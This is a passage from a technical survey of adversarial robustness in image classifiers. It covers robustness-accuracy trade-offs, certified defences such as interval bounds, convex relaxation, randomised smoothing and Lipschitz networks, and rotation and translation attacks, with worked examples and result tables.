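The fitted formula can be used to divide computation between network size and data. With good generated images, ten times as much computation should be used for about 3 times as many parameters and 3.3 times as many images. With the worst generator, another fit put most of the extra computation into a larger network. According to the formula, the record network of 2023 was too large for its dataset. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of computation to train a network with 79 million parameters instead of 267 million and gained almost a point, reaching 71.6%. They then trained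 a much larger network on 500 million images, counting repeats, with one real image for every seven generated ones, and reached 73.71% under AutoAttack.

They also predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with perfect images and unlimited computation. People in a small test scored about the same. Reaching that level would take around 10^30 arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 graphics processors from 2024. The network that scored 73.71% took a little over 10^21 operations.

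The advice on dividing computation has stronger support than the plateau, because networks that followed it beat the previous record, while the plateau lies far beyond any network trained in the study. All the networks in the fit were also WideResNets, a family of convolutional networks, and a different design could follow a different curve. The 2025 transformer is slight evidence of this. It too trained on 500 million images (10,000 epochs of 50,000), and it scored 1.3 points higher under attack and 2.1 points higher on clean images. This modest improvement still leaves it 15 points below the predicted limit, so it does not test that limit.

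### Why robustness can cost clean accuracy

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras et al., 2018) gives the standard argument that some loss of clean accuracy is unavoidable. It uses one strong feature and many weak ones, as in the earlier example adapted from Zhao. The label y is 1 or −1. The strong feature equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise. Each of the d weak features is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 2y/√d and standard deviation 1.

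Averaging the weak features cuts the standard deviation to 1/√d, so the mean is two standard deviations from zero and the sign of the average matches the label 97.7% of the time. An attacker who shifts every weak feature by 4/√d against the label moves the mean to −2y/√d, so the sign matches only 2.3% of the time. For d = 3,072, the shift is 0.07, which is too small to turn a strong feature of 1 into −1.

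Using a better classifier doesn't solve the problem. After the attack, an example of class 1 usually has a strong feature of 1 and weak features that point to −1. An unaltered example of class −1 looks the same whenever its strong feature is wrong, so the classifier has to treat the two alike. Suppose it misclassifies only 1% of unaltered examples in each class. Of 1,000 examples of class −1, 50 have the wrong strong feature. The classifier mislabels only ten of the 1,000, so it labels at least 40 of the 50 as −1. It therefore also labels at least 80% of the attacked examples that look like them as −1, and its robust accuracy is at most 0.95 × 20% = 19%.

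The best possible weighting of all the features gives clean accuracy of 99.2%, which falls to about 10% under this attack. Using the strong feature alone gives 95% with or without the attack. In this example, robustness lowers clean accuracy by about four points, however much data or computation the defender has.

### The measured cost

Papers on robust networks usually report clean accuracy but not what the same network would have achieved with ordinary training. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) makes that comparison for all 186 adversarially trained models on four RobustBench leaderboards. It subtracts the accuracy of an ordinarily trained model from the clean accuracy of each robust one. The ordinarily trained model is either the best on record for the dataset or one with the same architecture. For 94 models, no one had published a figure for the exact architecture, so the paper uses a closely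 related one. The table gives average differences in percentage points.

| Leaderboard | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Against the best ordinary model | Against the same or a similar architecture | Exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l_infinity | 98 | 87.5% | −12.0 | −7.6 | −7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, l_2 | 20 | 91.8% | −7.7 | −3.5 | −4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, l_infinity | 38 | 66.6% | −29.5 | −17.5 | −14.0 |
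| ImageNet, l_infinity | 30 | 73.1% | −17.9 | −8.5 | −8.5 |

The comparison with the best ordinary model exaggerates how much accuracy is lost by making a network robust. The best ImageNet model in the study, CoCa, was trained on billions of images, while 29 of the 30 robust ImageNet networks used no additional data. Bunzel also gives a comparison restricted to ordinary models without extra data, but CoCa's 91.0% is still the top figure there, so the filter evidently failed to exclude it.

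Comparing robust and ordinary networks matched by architecture is better, but it may understate how much clean accuracy is lost to robustness. About a quarter of the robust CIFAR-10 models for l_infinity used additional data, and generated images helped others, whereas the matching ordinary networks mostly had only the standard training set. Such differences matter in the few cases where robustness seems not to reduce clean accuracy. The best l_2 network on CIFAR-10 has a clean accuracy of 95.51%, slightly above the 95.34% of its ordinary counterpart, but the counterpart is a smaller network.

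The averages also include many old models. For the ten most robust CIFAR-10 networks under l_infinity, the average gap to the best ordinary model is 5.9 points, compared with 12.0 across all the networks. On CIFAR-100 the gap is still 21 points. With a hundred classes, there are fewer training images per class and more similar classes to confuse.

### Whether the cost can disappear

Tsipras and colleagues give an example which proves that accuracy and robustness can conflict, but it does not show that they conflict for photographs. The example depends on useful features that a small change can reverse. The usual perturbation budgets are meant to preserve a photograph's true class. Wherever they do, there must be a rule that classifies both the original and the altered image correctly, though it is an open question whether training can find it.

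The experiments with generated images suggest that much of the clean accuracy robust networks lose is due to too little training data. In Wu and colleagues' tests, clean and robust accuracy rose together until generated images made up most of the training set. Their best network classifies 95.8% of clean images correctly, slightly more than the 95.2% that Mądry and colleagues got in 2017 from ordinary training. Ordinarily trained networks now reach 99.5%, so a gap of 3.7 points remains.

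A small budget can even improve clean accuracy. In *RobustART* (2021), adversarial training on ImageNet with a budget of 0.5/255, an eighth of the usual one, raised the clean accuracy of transformers but lowered that of convolutional networks. Transformers have fewer built-in assumptions about images, so the altered images may act as extra training data for them.

Other proposals change the classifier or the definition of robustness. MixedNUTS, by Bai and colleagues, combines a robust network with an ordinary one. It loses the least clean accuracy of any model on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard for l_infinity, scoring 4.3 points below the best ordinary model. Pang and colleagues argue that accuracy and robustness conflict partly because of how the field defines robust error, and that a better definition could reconcile them.

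Larger networks may also help. *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning* (2022) found that adversarially trained networks became more accurate as they grew, though the best ordinary networks were still clearly more accurate. It suggests that even larger transformers with better training might close this gap entirely.

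## Proofs of robustness inside a norm ball

An attack that fails on an image may have missed an adversarial example. A certificate rules this out: it is a proof that no change within the budget alters the model's prediction on that image. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly and for which the proof succeeds. It can be too low, because a method may fail to prove something true, but it can't be too high. Accuracy under attack errs in the other direction, so the two figures bracket the true value, as *LiST* (2026) notes:

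certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack.

If a model has a certified accuracy of 60% on a set of test images, no future attack within the budget can push its accuracy on those images below 60%.

### Why exact verification is hard

With a fixed choice of which ReLUs are on (passing their input through) and which are off (giving zero), the network is a linear function, and its worst case in an l_infinity ball is routine to calculate. But if 100 ReLUs can each be on or off inside the ball, there are up to 2^100, or about 10^30, combinations to check.

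A clever search can skip many cases, but probably not always, because ReLUs can encode logical conditions. If a, b and c are each 0 or 1, then 1 − a is "not a", and 1 − max(1 − a − b − c, 0) equals 1 exactly when at least one of the three is 1. A network of such units can encode a long list of conditions, so that an adversarial example exists only if some choice of inputs meets all of them. Deciding whether such a choice exists is the satisfiability problem, which is NP-complete, and nobody knows a method that solves it quickly in every case. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) credit Katz and colleagues with the proof that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on certified networks. The result concerns the worst case, and particular networks can be much easier to verify.

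A complete verifier always reaches the right answer if it has enough time. An incomplete one either certifies the image or gives no answer, and it may give no answer for an image that is safe. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) reported that no complete method had worked on networks with more than about 100,000 activations, and that even networks of that size needed training that limited what they could learn.

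### Pushing an interval through a ReLU

The simplest incomplete method, interval bound propagation, computes the lowest and highest value each unit can take, one layer at a time. If an image has two values, x_1 = 0.6 and x_2 = 0.4, an l_infinity budget of 0.2 lets x_1 range from 0.4 to 0.8 and x_2 from 0.2 to 0.6.

Suppose one hidden unit computes x_1 − x_2 and applies a ReLU. The difference lies between 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 and 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so the unit's output lies between 0 and 0.6. A second unit computes x_1 + x_2, which lies between 0.6 and 1.4, and its ReLU changes nothing. Let the correct class's lead over its only rival be

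m = (second unit) − (first unit) − 0.1.

On the unaltered image, m is 0.7. The interval method combines the second unit's lowest value with the first unit's highest and gets a lower bound of 0.6 − 0.6 − 0.1 = −0.1. This bound is negative, so the method can't certify the image, even though the actual minimum of m is 0.3. The bound is too low because the second unit is lowest when x_1 = 0.4 and the first is highest when x_1 = 0.8, and no image has both values.

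This kind of error compounds with depth. For example, a layer with all its units switched on might turn (a, b) into ((a + b)/√2, (a − b)/√2). Applying it twice gives back (a, b), so a stack of 20 such layers returns its input unchanged. But the interval method widens each interval by a factor of √2 per layer, so after 20 layers its intervals are 1,024 times too wide.

### Convex relaxation

Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, keep track of how each unit's output depends on its input. Suppose a ReLU's input v lies between l < 0 and u > 0. Its output z is max(v, 0), a graph with a kink. They replace the graph with the smallest triangle that contains it:

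z ≥ 0, z ≥ v, and z ≤ u(v − l)/(u − l).

For the first unit above, l = −0.2 and u = 0.6, so z ≤ 0.75v + 0.15. Substituting v = x_1 − x_2 gives m ≥ 0.25x_1 + 1.75x_2 − 0.25. This lower bound is smallest at x_1 = 0.4 and x_2 = 0.2, where it equals 0.2, so the image is safe.

| Method | Lower bound on m | Certified? |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | −0.1 | No |
| Triangle relaxation | 0.2 | Yes |
| Exact | 0.3 | Yes |

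The triangle includes outputs that no real image produces. Zhao explains that this is harmless as long as the relaxation includes every output that a real image produces.

For a whole network, the relaxed problem is a linear program with a variable for every activation, and solving one for each image and each wrong class would take far too long. Wong and Kolter instead use the dual problem, where any feasible solution, even a poor one, gives a valid lower bound. They get a good solution from one backward pass through the network. This pass resembles ordinary backpropagation, except that a ReLU whose input could be positive or negative multiplies the signal by u/(u − l), which is 0.75 in the example, instead of by 0 or 1. They compute the bounds l and u by applying the same procedure layer by layer.

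This bound is a differentiable function of the weights, so a network can train on it directly. On MNIST with ε = 0.1, Wong and Kolter trained a convolutional network whose error provably stays below 5.8% under any attack within that limit. In concurrent work, Raghunathan and colleagues guaranteed an error of at most 35% using a different relaxation, a semidefinite program (which optimises over matrices), but their method covered only fully connected networks with two layers. On networks that small, the results were closer, and Wong and Kolter's method had lower guaranteed error but higher error on unperturbed images.

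### Why networks have to be trained for the proof

These methods fail on networks trained only with PGD. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) trained a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network with PGD at 8/255, and the network kept 41.6% accuracy under AutoAttack. A modern verifier, given up to ten minutes per image, certified none of the first 500 test images. Many of those images may well be safe, but PGD training lowers the loss only at the points the attack finds and does nothing to keep the bounds narrow.

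Certified training minimises a loss computed from the bounds. Crude interval bounds usually work better for this than tighter ones. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, cite Jovanović and colleagues' explanation that tighter relaxations make the training loss less continuous and so harder to optimise.

Training on intervals alone costs a lot of accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, it gives 67.5% clean and 56.0% certified accuracy. Recent methods therefore mix the two losses,

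(1 − α) × loss on adversarial examples + α × loss from interval bounds.

Lowering α raises clean accuracy. It also raises certified accuracy at first, but certified accuracy collapses once the bounds have too little influence. In Melis and colleagues' version, the adversarial part trains the network to imitate a PGD-trained one, and the resulting network reaches 79.2% clean and 65.1% certified accuracy.

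The mixed loss is no longer a guaranteed upper bound, but this doesn't weaken the certificates, because a separate verifier issues them after training. The verifier starts from relaxed bounds and, where these fail, splits an undecided ReLU into two cases and bounds each one. In the two-value example, m is at least 0.7 with the first unit off and at least 0.3 with it on, so one split gives the exact answer.

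### Randomised smoothing

The second route ignores the network's internals. Take any classifier f and build a new one, g, that adds random noise to the image many times, classifies every noisy copy with f, and returns the most common answer. The noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ in each value. Let p_A be the probability that f gives a noisy copy the top class, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that g's answer cannot change for any perturbation with an l_2 length below

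R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01,

R = 0.25 × (2.33 + 2.33) ≈ 1.16.

The proof shows that, among all classifiers that get 99% of the noisy copies right, the easiest to attack is one whose boundary is a flat plane at right angles to the attacker's change. For 1% of the noisy copies to fall beyond it, the plane must be 2.33 standard deviations from the image, a distance of 1.16. Moving the image that far puts it on the plane and ties the vote, and any smaller move leaves the majority intact. Since such a classifier could exist, nobody can certify a larger radius from the two probabilities alone.

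The guarantee is much weaker in l_infinity. A change of at most e to each of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 values can have an l_2 length of up to 55.4e, so an l_2 radius of 1.16 guarantees an l_infinity radius of only 1.16/55.4 = 0.021, or about 5/255. Covering the usual 8/255 takes an l_2 radius of 1.74. At the same noise level, that requires f to be wrong on at most about one noisy copy in 4,000.

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so g has to estimate it by sampling. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) follows common practice in using 10,000 noisy copies and allows roughly a one in a thousand chance of a false certificate. These settings limit the certified radius. Even if all 10,000 copies get the same label, p_A might be as low as 0.9993, which gives a radius of 1.60 at σ = 0.5, short of 1.74. With 100,000 copies the limit rises only to 1.91.

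Smoothing does scale to large networks, because the proof assumes nothing about f. Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet results show what it costs:

| l_2 radius | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Best σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | 44% | 12% | 1.00 |

More noise allows larger radii but destroys more of the image. These radii are also small for images of this size. An l_2 change of 0.5, spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 colour image, moves each value by a third of one pixel level, whereas the usual l_infinity budget on ImageNet is four levels.

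Later versions clean each noisy copy with a diffusion model before classifying it, so f can be an ordinary classifier. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) found that the diffusion model estimates the noise inaccurately at larger radii, so the classifier receives unfamiliar images. Training the classifier to handle these images raised certified accuracy on MNIST at radius 1.25 from 89.8% to 92.0%. Certification is also slow. In the CIFAR-10 set-up in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, each certificate requires running 10,000 noisy copies through a denoiser with 50 million parameters and a classifier with 87 million.

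### Lipschitz-bounded networks

Some networks provide a certificate from a single forward pass. A function has Lipschitz constant L if its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input. If the class scores have constant L in l_2, no perturbation shorter than

(highest score − second-highest score) / (√2 L)

can change the prediction. The √2 is there because an attacker can lower one score while raising the other. With L = 1 and top scores of 3.0 and 2.2, the radius is 0.57.

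Every standard feed-forward network without attention layers has some Lipschitz constant, but computing it exactly is NP-hard even with two layers. Multiplying the constants of the layers gives an upper bound, but it is usually too loose to be useful. For example, 20 layers with a constant of 2 each give a bound of about a million. Designers therefore build each layer to have a constant of 1, often from orthogonal matrices, which preserve length. The 20 layers on which the interval method failed are built this way, so the product of their constants is exactly 1.

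Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, scaled this design to two billion parameters. They use training updates that keep the weight matrices orthogonal, apart from small rounding errors, which they correct periodically. The network mixes neighbouring pixels by shifting parts of the image instead of using convolutions. On CIFAR-10, with added images from a diffusion model, their best network has 92.7% clean accuracy. Its certified accuracy is 81.7% at an l_2 radius of 36/255 (0.14) and 55.8% at 108/255 (0.42). The extra images help here, as they do in PGD training, and raised one smaller network's certified accuracy at the larger radius from 43.3% to 54.9%.

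On ImageNet at radius 1, LipNeXt reaches 22.4% certified accuracy, well below the 37% that smoothing reached in 2019, but LipNeXt's guarantee involves no sampling and no chance of error. Brau and colleagues point out that attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant, and they know of no transformer certified by a Lipschitz bound at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. Yet the most robust CIFAR-10 networks under attack now include a transformer.

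A Lipschitz constraint gives a certificate only if it holds everywhere. Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026), in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, penalise violations at randomly sampled points near the training images. Their best MNIST model kept about 53% accuracy under PGD at ε = 0.2. They rightly call this robustness empirical, since the network could still violate the constraint between the samples.

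### Certified and empirical scores compared

In Melis and colleagues' comparison, SortNet, another Lipschitz-bounded design, has the highest certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with 40.4%. The best standard ReLU network reaches 35.8%. The leading uncertified networks score about 75% under AutoAttack.

Loose proofs explain little of this difference. Melis and colleagues trained pairs of networks with the same seven-layer architecture, using PGD for one network in each pair and training the other for certification.

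| Data and budget | Training | Clean | AutoAttack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | PGD | 99.4% | 93.8% | about 0% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | Certified | 98.9% | 94.6% | 94.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | PGD | 88.7% | 72.4% | about 0% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Certified | 79.2% | 68.4% | 65.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | PGD | 73.6% | 42.0% | about 0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Certified | 53.7% | 36.7% | 35.8% |

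(The zeros are estimates: the verifier failed on all of the first ten images it tried for each PGD-trained network.)

For the certified network in the last row, the true robust accuracy lies between 35.8% and 36.7%, so the proof underestimates it by at most 0.9 points. Training for certification instead of with PGD lowers accuracy under attack by another 5.3 points. The remaining 33 points separate this small PGD-trained network from the 2025 transformer, which scores 75.0% and was trained on far more images. Part of that difference is still due to certification, because current verifiers can't handle networks as large as the transformer. On MNIST there is hardly any gap, and the certified network does slightly better under attack than the PGD-trained one.

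### Outside the guarantee

A certificate covers only changes inside one norm ball. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel can change the values along an edge by much more than 8/255, so proofs about rotations and shifts need separate bounds. The guarantee's value also depends on the assumption that every image in the ball has the same true class.

A certificate also does not show that the prediction is right. If a network confidently classifies a cat as a dog, the certificate proves only that it will give the same wrong label throughout the ball. Certified accuracy does not count such images as successes, but identifying them requires the test set's labels, which a system in use does not have.

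Wong and Kolter suggest using certificates as an alarm that flags every input whose predicted class could change under a perturbation of at most ε. An adversarial example within ε of a correctly classified image always sets off the alarm, because the original image is within ε of it and the network classifies the two differently. Some harmless images will set it off too. However, an attacker who perturbs an image by more than ε may reach an input where the network predicts the same wrong label for everything within ε. The wrong label can then be certified, in which case the alarm does not go off.

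## Attacks by rotation and translation

Tilting a camera slightly or moving it sideways changes a photograph's pixels without changing what it shows. The new image usually lies far outside the norm balls of the previous sections. Ordinary image classifiers perform badly under such changes, and training them against small pixel changes hardly helps.

Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Manitest*, measured the smallest combination of shifting, rotating and rescaling that changes a classifier's answer, and found that standard convolutional networks for natural images were not robust to even slight combinations. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples*, moved each pixel by its own small distance, kept the movements of neighbouring pixels similar, and used gradients to find movements that cause misclassification. Their attack succeeded on about 99% of images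 against two undefended CIFAR-10 networks.

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, used a simpler attack that rotated and shifted the whole image. They found that a few random tries were often enough to fool a network. The paper appeared at a conference in 2019.

### Measuring a shift with a norm

In a CIFAR-10 image of alternating black and white vertical stripes, each two pixels wide, moving the pattern one pixel to the right switches half the pixels in every row between black and white. This changes 1,536 of the 3,072 values by 1 each, so the l_2 length of the change is √1,536 ≈ 39, while the usual l_2 budget is 0.5. The greatest possible distance between two CIFAR-10 images is √3,072 ≈ 55, so a shift that most people would not notice covers about 70% of it.

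Stripes are an extreme case. In an image that brightens evenly from black at the left edge to white at the right, a one-pixel shift changes each value by 1/31, or 0.032, and the l_2 length of the change is 1.8. The change of 0.032 per value is still just above 8/255, and any image that goes from black to white across its width must have a step at least this large somewhere. The same shift changes nothing in a plain grey image. The norm of the change from a small shift therefore depends heavily on how much fine detail the image has.

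Fawzi and Frossard also point out that once an object no longer overlaps its old position, moving or turning it more adds nothing to the l_2 distance. They therefore add up the small l_2 changes along the shortest path of gradually transformed images, so that a large turn counts for more than a slight shift.

### Three numbers for the attacker to choose

The attacker picks an angle ψ and a shift (δu, δv). A pixel at position (u, v), measured from the centre of the image, moves to (u′, v′), where

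u′ = u cos ψ − v sin ψ + δu,

v′ = u sin ψ + v cos ψ + δv.

A rotation of ψ = 30° and a horizontal shift of δu = 3 move a pixel at (10, 0) to (11.66, 5). Positions like this fall between pixels, so each value in the new image is a weighted average of the four nearest values in the old one (bilinear interpolation). Black fills the areas the old image no longer covers.

Engstrom and colleagues allowed rotations of up to 30° either way and shifts of roughly 10% of the image size in each direction. This is 3 pixels on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 24 pixels on their ImageNet images of 299 by 299. They compared three ways to find a harmful transformation:

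- Gradient steps. The transformation is differentiable, so backpropagation gives the gradient of the loss with respect to ψ, δu and δv. From a random start, the attack takes 200 steps, each a hundredth of the parameter's range.
- Grid search. The attack tries five shifts in each direction with 31 angles, which makes 5 × 5 × 31 = 775 combinations. On CIFAR-10, the angles are 2° apart and the shifts 1.5 pixels apart.
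- Worst of 10. The attack tries ten random transformations and keeps the one on which the network does worst.

Grid search works here because there are only three parameters. In pixel space, a grid with two settings for each value of a CIFAR-10 image would have 2^3,072 points. Grid search and worst-of-10 need only the network's outputs, so an attacker without access to the weights can use them.

*Pareto Adversarial Robustness* (2021) later replaced the three parameters with six, so that the attack also covers scaling, and capped the norm of the parameter vector. The attack is therefore norm-bounded again, but the bound limits movement instead of changes in pixel values.

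### Accuracy under the three attacks

The table gives the results for networks with standard training.

| Dataset | Clean | One random transformation | Gradient, 200 steps | Worst of 10 | Grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.3% | 94.2% | 79.8% | 73.3% | 26.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.6% | 60.9% | 62.7% | 20.1% | 2.8% |
| ImageNet | 76.0% | 63.4% | 63.1% | 47.8% | 31.4% |

A single random transformation lowers accuracy on CIFAR-10 by almost 32 points, but some images are more vulnerable than others. If all were equally vulnerable, only 0.609^10, or 0.7%, of the images would be classified correctly under all ten of ten random transformations. The actual figure was 20.1%, so some images must be classified correctly under nearly every transformation while others are misclassified under many. Engstrom and colleagues found the same pattern across a grid of 775 transformations. Most images were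 misclassified under only a few of them, but a sizeable minority were misclassified under a fifth or more.

On CIFAR-10, rotations lower accuracy much more than shifts do. The grid leaves 24.7% accuracy with rotations alone and 66.2% with shifts alone. On MNIST, the attack is much more effective when it combines the two. Accuracy is 71.0% with rotations alone and 89.8% with shifts alone, so at least 60.8% of the digits withstand both attacks when they are applied separately, but only 26.0% withstand the combinations.

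Standard training on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet uses randomly cropped images, which helps the network handle shifts. Without the crops, ImageNet accuracy under the grid fell from 31.4% to 16.5%.

### Why gradient steps do no better than chance

On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, 200 gradient steps lowered accuracy about as much as one random transformation. PGD works well in pixel space, where runs from different starts end at similar losses. To see how rotation and translation differ, Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss of individual images against angle and shift. The plots had many peaks, most of them low. On MNIST there were fewer peaks, but also wide flat areas with no slope to follow.

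The attack's 200 steps, each a hundredth of the range, were enough to cross the whole range twice, but it climbs the nearest peak and stays there. In a space of 3,072 dimensions, a point that is a peak in some directions probably still has others that lead upwards, but with three parameters there are few directions to try. Engstrom and colleagues also suspect that the bumps are such an obstacle because there are so few dimensions.

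Suppose that only angles between 12° and 16° fool a network on some image. The grid search tests 12°, 14° and 16°, so it finds an angle that works. If ten angles are drawn at random between −30° and 30°, there is about a 50% chance that all ten miss the interval. A gradient run succeeds only if it starts where the gradient leads to this interval. Real images can be worse, because the angles that fool a network often form several separate intervals.

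The comparison is a little unfair to the gradient attack, which the paper describes as using a single random start. If it used ten starts and kept the worst point it passed through, it would do at least as well as worst-of-10, because it would include ten random tries. But it would need 2,000 gradient computations per image, while the grid needs 775 ordinary runs of the network and no gradients. On an ImageNet network trained on transformed images, accuracy was 66.0% with no attack and 66.1% under the gradient attack, while the grid lowered it to 32.9%.

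### Networks trained against pixel changes

Engstrom and colleagues ran the same attacks on networks trained with PGD in l_infinity. The last three columns of the table give accuracy under grid search.

| Network | Clean | One random transformation | Shifts only | Rotations only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, standard | 99.3% | 94.2% | 89.8% | 71.0% | 26.0% |
| MNIST, l_infinity | 98.7% | 88.0% | 34.1% | 72.0% | 1.2% |
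| CIFAR-10, standard | 92.6% | 60.9% | 66.2% | 24.7% | 2.8% |
| CIFAR-10, l_infinity | 80.2% | 58.3% | 59.0% | 21.0% | 6.0% |

Xiao and colleagues found a similar weakness using their smoother movements. Their attack succeeded on 49% and 32% of images against two PGD-trained CIFAR-10 networks, while Carlini and Wagner's pixel attack succeeded on 21% and 14%.

From these results, Engstrom and colleagues concluded that robustness to pixel changes and robustness to movement are largely orthogonal. They also combined the two attacks, running PGD on top of random transformations and on top of the grid, and found that the losses in accuracy roughly added up. That is a larger loss than if the two kinds of robustness were independent. For example, if 70% of images withstand PGD and 60% withstand movement, 42% would withstand both under independence, but only 30% would if the losses add up.

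The word "orthogonal" fits the CIFAR-10 results fairly well, but not the MNIST ones. l_infinity training lowered the MNIST network's accuracy under shifts from 89.8% to 34.1%. If the two kinds of robustness were unrelated, that accuracy should not have changed.

Tramèr and Boneh offer an explanation in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*. They take the example with one strong feature and many weak ones, which Tsipras and colleagues had used to show that robustness can reduce clean accuracy, and arrange the features as a picture. The weak features all follow the same distribution, so moving them around has no important effect. But a small movement can put the strong feature in any of N positions, where N is 49 for shifts of up to 3 pixels. A classifier has to rely on the strong feature to withstand l_infinity changes, but to withstand movement it has to ignore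 every position where that feature might land. Tramèr and Boneh prove that its average error under the two attacks can be lower than 50%, the error rate of guessing, by an amount at most of order 1/√N.

On real images, robustness to one attack conflicts less with robustness to the other. Tramèr and Boneh trained networks against both pixel changes and movement, using whichever altered version of each image had the higher loss. On CIFAR-10, with an l_infinity budget of 4/255, the network classified 65.7% of images correctly under both attacks, tried one after the other. Separate networks trained for one attack each reached 71.0% against pixel changes and about 83% against movement, so a single network could have reached 71.0% if the two goals did not conflict. On MNIST, the network trained on both attacks reached 83.8%, compared with a possible 91.4%.

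These networks were much weaker against an attacker who mixes the two changes, even when the attacker has to split the budget between them. At an even split, for example, the attacker may rotate by up to 15°, shift by up to 1.5 pixels and change each value by half of ε. These mixed attacks lowered accuracy from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST. Mixing l_infinity with l_1 changes lowered accuracy less, from 61.1% to 58.0% on CIFAR-10.

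In *Can we have it all?*, Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues (2021) studied random rotations, which are closer to ordinary use. They trained VGG16, a standard convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 in several ways.

| Training | Clean | PGD, 8/255 | Random rotations up to 180° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.9% | 0.1% | 34.0% |
| Randomly rotated images | 85.0% | 0.0% | 83.8% |
| PGD | 80.1% | 44.9% | 33.1% |
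| PGD on randomly rotated images | 54.6% | 32.8% | 53.7% |
| PGD first, then randomly rotated images | 85.5% | 0.0% | 84.0% |
| Randomly rotated images first, then both, gradually harder | 66.6% | 37.2% | 63.0% |

Adding rotations to PGD training lowered accuracy under PGD by 12 points. Training for one kind of robustness after the other did not help, because the network lost the first kind while learning the second. Raising the angles and the perturbation budget step by step worked better, but accuracy was still well below that of the specialised networks on each test.

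Kamath and colleagues see a progressive trade-off in both directions, but their evidence is uneven. PGD training without rotations left accuracy on rotated images almost the same as ordinary training did (33.1% against 34.0%), which agrees with Engstrom and colleagues. The trade-off appears instead in the share of images whose predicted label stays the same after a rotation, which fell as the training budget grew. Part of the 12-point loss may also come from the harder task of recognising objects at every angle with a network of the same size. It seems safe to say that robustness to pixel changes does not bring robustness to rotation and translation, and that training for both reduces each somewhat. Whether increasing one kind of robustness reduces the other seems to depend on the dataset.

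### Training on transformed images

The obvious defence is to rotate and shift the training images at random. Engstrom and colleagues also trained against the worst of ten random transformations, a low-compute approximation of the inner maximum in adversarial training. Each image then needs ten forward passes and one backward pass, rather than one forward and one backward. If both kinds of pass take equally long, that is 11/2 = 5.5 times the computation. Engstrom and colleagues give a figure of roughly six.

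Their other defence keeps the network unchanged. It classifies several copies of each input image, randomly shifted by up to 5% and rotated by up to 15°, and returns the most common label. The table gives accuracy under the grid attack, with clean accuracy on ImageNet in the last column. "Wider" means training on rotations of up to 40° and shifts of about 13%, which exceed the attacker's limits.

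| Defence | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | ImageNet, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0% | 2.8% | 31.4% | 76.0% |
| Random transformations | 95.8% | 58.9% | 32.9% | 66.0% |
| Worst of 10 | 97.3% | 69.2% | 52.8% | 76.1% |
| Worst of 10, wider | 97.9% | 71.2% | 50.2% | 74.6% |
| Worst of 10, wider, with voting | 98.5% | 81.5% | 56.2% | 73.4% |

Training on random rotations and translations nearly eliminates the vulnerability on MNIST. On ImageNet it raises accuracy under attack by only 1.5 points and lowers clean accuracy by 10. Worst-of-10 training improves ImageNet accuracy under attack far more, without lowering clean accuracy. This is a much better trade-off than adversarial training usually achieves in pixel space, though Engstrom and colleagues do not explain why.

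Voting can also reduce accuracy. On CIFAR-10, it lowered the standard network's clean accuracy from 92.6% to 80.4%, because that network often misclassifies the transformed copies. On MNIST, it lowered the standard network's accuracy under the grid from 26.0% to 18.8%. If the attacker has already rotated an image by 30°, the defender's copies can be as much as 45° from upright, further than any training image. This would explain why, on MNIST, voting slightly hurt the networks trained on rotations of up to 30° and slightly helped those trained on rotations of up to 40°.

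The votes are random, and several defences in earlier sections looked strong only because their randomness made a gradient attack fail. That can't have happened here, since the grid search uses no gradients.

### Black borders and lost pixels

Shifting an image pushes part of it out of the frame and leaves a black strip on the other side. Networks might fail because they have lost information or because the strip is unfamiliar. To test this, Engstrom and colleagues trained and attacked networks on images placed on a black canvas large enough that no transformation cut anything off. Accuracy under the grid search was 6.6% on CIFAR-10 and 15.4% on ImageNet. ImageNet accuracy without the canvas was higher, at 31.4%, so lost pixels do not explain the failures.

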